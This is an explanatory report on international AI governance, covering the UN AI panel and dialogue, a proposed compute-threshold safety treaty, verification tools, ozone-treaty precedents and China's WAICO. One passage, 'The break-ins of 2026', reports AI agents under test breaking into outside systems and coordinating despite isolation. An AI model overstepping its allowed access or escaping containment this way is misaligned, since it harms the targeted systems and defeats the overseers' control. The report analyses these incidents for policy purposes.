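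The first meeting produced no agreed policy. Its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September that identified areas of convergence. The protection of children stood out among them, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The center, a research group at New York University, says that including every country gives the dialogue legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum all of them will accept.

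More depends on the second dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs have to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. That would be quick compared with progress on climate, but turning common understandings into a rule would still take several more steps.

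### The other five recommendations

The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the panel and the dialogue from existing resources, drawing on a working group of UN agencies, instead of giving them the AI office that was supposed to serve them. The UN's existing Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could have done the job, but governments were unwilling to let it, according to Tony Oweke in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes UN agencies competing for mandates and shrinking donations. GPD had feared an office with too much control, but the panel instead depends on agencies that compete with each other.

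Parts of the standards exchange and the data framework exist in other forms. The International Telecommunication Union (a UN agency) and its partners opened an online database of AI standards in 2025. It provides the register but not a forum for judging the standards. Governments also set up a working group on data governance under the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development.

Access has lagged behind. In February 2026 Guterres was still seeking money for a global fund with a $3 billion target. The General Assembly only encouraged UN agencies to use the panel's and dialogue's work for capacity-building within their existing resources. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that Zambia abstained from a UN committee's November 2026 vote on an AI resolution because poorer countries had no secure funding to take a meaningful part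 in the next dialogue.

### Two scientific reports

Both the UN Scientific Panel and the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, are candidates for the role of Commission. The report grew out of the AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. About 30 countries, along with the UN, the European Union and the OECD, nominated advisers to the first full edition.

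The Safety Report concentrates on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and how to manage those risks. The UN Scientific Panel has to cover much more, including health, education, agriculture, the economy, human rights and culture, so the Panel is closer to the Commission that Ho and colleagues described.

The narrower report may be more useful to a government deciding whether to regulate frontier AI. Frontier states, whose agreement alone might be enough to start a Governance Organization, need detailed evidence about dangerous capabilities more than they need a chapter on agriculture. But poorer countries have little reason to trust an assessment that began as a British project and leaves out much of what they care about.

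The Advisory Body suggested that the panel build on the Safety Report, and having Bengio as a shared chair should make that easier. The division of labour could work well, with one group assessing the technical risks in depth and the other examining what they mean for countries with different needs. But sharing a chair also makes the two reports less independent than they look. If both reach the same conclusion, a sceptical government can attribute the agreement to Bengio's influence.

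### Politics and the panel

Ho and colleagues feared that political pressure would compromise the Commission's experts. The UN Scientific Panel has some protection against this because its mandate does not require governments to approve its text, although its co-chairs have to hear governments' views in the General Assembly up to twice a year. By contrast, governments review IPCC reports and approve the summaries for policymakers, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicized. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that developing countries wanted governments to have some say in running the AI panel, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

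Politics still affected the panel, starting with its appointment, and the two leading frontier AI states wanted very different things from it. The United States objected to the panel in its present form, demanding a recorded vote in February 2026 and calling the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. Ukraine abstained, objecting that the Russian nominee helped to run a state-owned bank. China supported the panel but urged it to treat capacity-building as a core issue, which would direct its work towards development.

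Corporate influence is a separate worry. The Council on Foreign Relations counts four of the 40 members as having their main jobs at large American technology companies. Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel also has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The General Assembly requires candidates and members to disclose conflicts of interest, but disclosure does not remove them. The Assembly also did not write rules for how the panel should handle evidence or disagreement. Britain urged the members to agree on such procedures and publish them.

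The panel has been politicized, but mainly in the fights over its membership and mandate. Its preliminary report shows little sign that governments or companies softened it. However, this independence also means that no government has endorsed the findings. Governments approve IPCC summaries line by line, which is slow but makes it awkward for them to dispute the science afterwards. The United States has made no such commitment to the AI panel's work, and a Governance Organization would need US agreement more than any other country's.

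Governments could also bargain over the panel's future. In November 2026 the UN committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI, partly about support for the panel and the dialogue, by 79 votes to 57. The United States, Britain and the European Union all objected, the EU partly because the text was meant to influence a separate UN process before substantive talks had begun. The General Assembly may decide at the 2027 review whether the panel and the dialogue continue on their present terms. By then the panel's first members will have served for about 19 months and, if they keep to schedule, published two reports.

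## The case for starting with binding rules or shared access

Seventeen years passed between the founding of the IPCC and the first binding limits on greenhouse gases. Researchers who expect dangerous AI sooner than that would rather negotiate rules now and improve them as the science develops. Many poorer governments, however, have little advanced AI to regulate and want more access to it, which is mainly what China's new organization, WAICO, offers.

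### A treaty that starts at a threshold

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the agreements that researchers and campaigners had proposed since 2023 and proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty". The treaty's main obligations would apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power (compute), measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), so most AI would be unaffected.

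Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals that put this threshold anywhere from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range, but they name no figure themselves. They would have national AI safety institutes set the threshold and keep revising it, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If, for example, the compute needed halved every year, a model that takes 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today would be above a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, but in three years a developer could build its equal with 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, a quarter of the threshold. The institutes would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would bring more developers under the rules.

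Above the threshold, the institutes or other public bodies would test a model repeatedly during its development, with access to its internal workings. The responsible government would have to pause the work unless the testers were convinced the risk was acceptable. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and risk management, and cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute each used. Several earlier proposals would let an international laboratory train models that nobody else may build. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt such a laboratory, so a Collaborative that trained frontier models would face the same audits as a company.

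The paper discusses five processes that a treaty depends on: building scientific consensus, setting standards, auditing, verifying compliance and giving states incentives to join. It separates what governments could do soon from what needs more research, but doesn't give an order for building the five. Security and governance audits could begin soon, since other high-risk industries already have them. Reporting by cloud companies and procedures for reporting incidents could also begin soon. The threshold level, model tests and chip tracking need more work. Scientific consensus would grow alongside the treaty, through regular reports from the institutes, whereas for the Advisory Body, shared science comes before binding powers.

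The proposal is weakest on testing. The UK's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, so the burden of proof matters a great deal. Luca Righetti, a researcher Scholefield and colleagues discuss, wants tests so demanding that a model which passes them is plainly dangerous. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require developers to show that their models are safe, though they concede that nobody can yet do this fully. The treaty is closer to the second approach. Applied strictly with today's tests, it could stop every model above the threshold. The United States and China, whose membership Scholefield and colleagues consider essential, would be unlikely to sign on those terms.

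### What inspectors could check

A treaty also needs a way to detect cheating. Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial records, which show where chips go, as the most feasible method. Remote sensing, such as infrared imaging of data centres, ranks second, and on-site inspections rank third. Devices built into the chips rank last because they need more research and might require companies to replace or refit hardware already in use.

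The feasible methods are better at finding large computers than at revealing what they are doing. A satellite can pick out a data centre by its heat, but a centre training a forbidden model may look much like one answering customers' questions. To tell them apart, an inspector would need the operator's records or access to the machines.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, went through 24 tools that the nuclear agency uses to evaluate states and looked for an AI equivalent of each. The study takes no side on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". Three of the tools give a sense of the range:

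| Nuclear tool | AI equivalent | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | Public collection of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | High: researchers could build it without anyone's consent |
| Voluntary reporting | Companies publish compute use, test results and incidents | Medium: depends on companies' willingness |
| Itemized list of nuclear material | Confidential inventory of all hardware in a data centre | Low: needs a central body with power to demand it |

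The IAEA looks for discrepancies between what states declare, what its inspectors find and what others publish. An AI database could supply only the published information. Krawec notes that the hardware inventory requires an existing verification body. Governments that insist on reliable verification before they create an inspectorate would therefore be waiting for evidence that only an inspectorate can collect. They could start the database and the reporting now, write rules around what those can detect, and add inspections later.

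### Letting a few states go first

A treaty among the frontier states alone could cover most of the danger and would be easier to negotiate than a wider one. PauseAI, a campaign group whose plan Scholefield and colleagues review, prioritizes the United States and China, followed by the European Union. If the United States and China joined, the import ban that Trager and colleagues propose would put real pressure on other states.

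The usual reply is that states resist rules they had no part in writing. The United States and the Soviet Union led the drafting of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India called it discriminatory and has never joined, while France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, stayed out until 1992. Guterres made the argument about AI in Shanghai in July 2026, saying that the technology cannot be governed "by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

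The nuclear example supports both sides. Nearly every country eventually accepted a treaty that two rivals had largely written, but some of the countries that mattered most held out. Most of the states left out of a first AI agreement would not be training frontier models, so their absence would do little harm at first. It would do more harm once they could train such models or host data centres for companies escaping the rules.

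### The ozone treaties

The agreements that protect the ozone layer are the best historical case for making rules early, and also for letting latecomers change them. Governments and scientists moved in alternation:

| Date | Governments | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | Adopt the Vienna Convention, which commits them to cooperate and do research but limits no chemicals | |
| May 1985 | | Report severe ozone loss over Antarctica |
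| September 1987 | Adopt the Montreal Protocol, under which industrialized countries are to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s | Publish the first results of research flights over Antarctica two weeks later, which point strongly to chlorine from CFCs |
| March 1988 | | Find ozone loss over the northern hemisphere as well |
| June 1990 | Agree to phase out CFCs by 2000 and create a fund for poorer countries | |

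The negotiators in Montreal did have some science. Chemists had warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, and models predicted gradual losses. But nobody had yet explained the Antarctic hole, so the negotiators left it out of their calculations. They agreed on a moderate cut and made it easy to tighten. Members could deepen the cuts on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote, provided the majority accounted for at least half of members' consumption, and the decision would bind even those who had voted against it. When stronger evidence arrived, governments already had a working agreement that they could tighten.

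Only about two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol on the first day. It gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and required members to ban imports of CFCs from non-members. China and India still refused to join. They had done little to cause the problem and did not want to pay for costlier substitutes. In 1990 the members created a fund with $160 million for its first three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. They also changed the voting rule so that tighter cuts would need a majority of both developing and industrialized countries. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

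In this case latecomers did resist rules that others had written, and the founders won them over within five years by offering money and votes. Starting with the rules also avoided the loop between the Collaborative and the Governance Organization, because the founders had enough reason to obey without a reward and the fund paid only countries that had accepted obligations.

AI differs from CFCs in two ways that weaken the comparison. A tonne of a given CFC does the same damage whoever makes it and whenever they make it, whereas the danger from a given amount of compute grows as algorithms improve. Scientists could also measure ozone to check whether the treaty was working, but they have no comparable measurement of how close the world is to losing control of an AI system.

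Military rivalry is a bigger difference between AI and ozone. No government feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage by secretly making refrigerants, so countries could tolerate some cheating and long delays. One undeclared AI project might defeat the purpose of a treaty, so verification among frontier states is much more important than it was for ozone. The ten-year delay is easier to copy than it looks, though, because a country that trains no frontier models loses nothing by accepting a threshold far above anything it plans to build.

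### WAICO and access first

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai, meant to promote cooperation and global governance and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The agreement also covers its functions, structure, membership and voting.

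Its priorities are clearer from two other accounts. The Xinhua reporters 孙 and 周 (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, put international cooperation on capacity-building first, followed by practical projects that match countries' needs with what others can supply, and then support for the UN's role. A group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, in RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), gives the main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Set against the four institutions, the plans look like this:

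| Institution | WAICO's announced work |
|---|---|
| Commission | Exchange of policies and good practice, but no scientific assessment |
| Governance Organization | Common technical standards, but no monitoring of compliance |
| Collaborative | Training, technical cooperation, matching supply with demand, open-source AI |
| Safety Project | Joint research, with no programme specifically on safety |

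WAICO is therefore closest to a Collaborative, though nobody has announced that it will train frontier models. It has no known compliance conditions either. According to 孙 and 周, joining will not place unnecessary constraints on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others.

The first 29 signatories of the World AI Cooperation Organization's agreement were China, 22 other countries in Africa and Asia, and six in Europe and Latin America, including Russia, Serbia and Brazil (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). The United States was not among them, and almost certainly no member of the European Union was. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania (Fudan University, 2026, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*). By 9 November there were 38 founding members,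 and China had become the first to ratify the agreement (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). China was still working to get the organization running.

The most concrete offer so far comes from China. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. He also promised AI cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. Spread evenly over the 134 countries in the UN's developing-country bloc, the training comes to about seven places per country per year, which could help a small ministry but would not give a country an AI industry.

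Access of this kind could still make rules easier to introduce later. A government can't apply a safety standard without people who understand the technology, and officials who have worked together on training and technical standards may find it easier to negotiate about risk. WAICO also has a frontier state as host and members that Western-led bodies have struggled to attract. Those members could later attach safety conditions to new projects.

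Benefits that members have already received are harder to make conditional. Nobody can take back a training course or an open-source model, so a member that rejected later rules would lose only future benefits. Suppliers can, however, withdraw cloud computing and online services. The ozone fund had similar leverage over its recipients because it paid for projects over many years. The IAEA also began by promoting a technology, but suppliers of nuclear material were later required to insist on safeguards, and no such rule exists for AI.

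WAICO could also make it harder for anyone else to found a Governance Organization. In the earlier example, a middle-income state would join because access through the Collaborative was worth 6 units more than it could get elsewhere. If WAICO supplied 4 of those units without conditions, the Collaborative would add only 2, and joining would yield 2 + 2 − 5 = −1, so the state would stay out. A modest training programme is unlikely to have that much effect, but free access to strong Chinese models might.

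The split in membership is as serious a problem as the missing conditions. The international testing network that could do much of the conditional treaty's work includes the United States but not China. WAICO includes China but not the United States, so neither body could enforce a pause on both countries.

### The break-ins of 2026

Two of the Advisory Body's three thresholds for considering an agency are uncontainable AI and untraceable AI, and events in 2026 bear on both. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its August 2026 *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. In *An alignment assessment of recent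 cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its own models entered real outside systems during tests.

These were failures of containment, but people found out what had happened and which companies were responsible, so the incidents do not meet the test of untraceable AI. Whether they meet the containment test depends on its wording. The agents did not escape human control for good, but the Advisory Body referred to the *prospect* of uncontainable systems, which is more credible when companies have failed to contain their current systems. Signs of superintelligence, the third threshold, are still disputed.

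The incidents happened during testing, so a rule that applied only at a model's release would have come too late, whereas the conditional treaty would apply during development. An auditor could have checked whether the test systems were properly cut off from the internet without first settling how to prove a model safe. Security audits, which Scholefield and colleagues consider ready to introduce, are therefore a better starting point than a general power to approve models.

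Scholefield and colleagues wanted procedures for reporting incidents because they expected that people might act only after concrete harm. METR and Anthropic published their findings without a treaty, but other governments should not have to depend on a company's willingness to disclose.

### Bridgetown and self-regulation

Guterres raised the same point at the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he asked governments to develop a framework within a year and to establish independent oversight. He also called for credible evaluations of powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. These requests go well beyond the UN's existing panel and dialogue, neither of which can carry out inspections.

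A year is very little time to negotiate an international agreement. Governments took 30 months after the Vienna Convention to agree on the Montreal Protocol, which built on it. Governments could perhaps agree on incident reports and security audits for AI by late 2027, but a full treaty with a compute threshold and inspectors looks much less likely.

The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action was mostly about access. It urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed giving countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of chips. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

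The regional pools could connect shared access with binding rules better than training courses or open-source models do. A pool's operator can identify its users, record how much compute they use and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. The conditional treaty would place these same duties on cloud companies. If governments imposed them on pool operators from the start, poorer countries would get access early and there would be computing facilities for the rules to govern.

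The United States has preferred to let the industry regulate itself, and in September 2026 it reached an agreement with AI executives along those lines. This approach has merit because companies know their systems best, they can change their practices faster than diplomats can amend a treaty, and voluntary standards sometimes become law. But companies would be judging their own products, a promise made in Washington does not bind a developer in China, and the rest of the world would have no say.

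Self-regulation may also work best when companies fear stricter rules. American CFC producers opposed controls for years, then supported international limits in 1986, partly because they expected domestic rules that would not apply to their foreign competitors. Krawec suggests that governments could use the threat of legislation to get AI companies to disclose more. An agreement that makes American legislation less likely would weaken that pressure, although companies selling in the European Union would still have to comply with its AI law.
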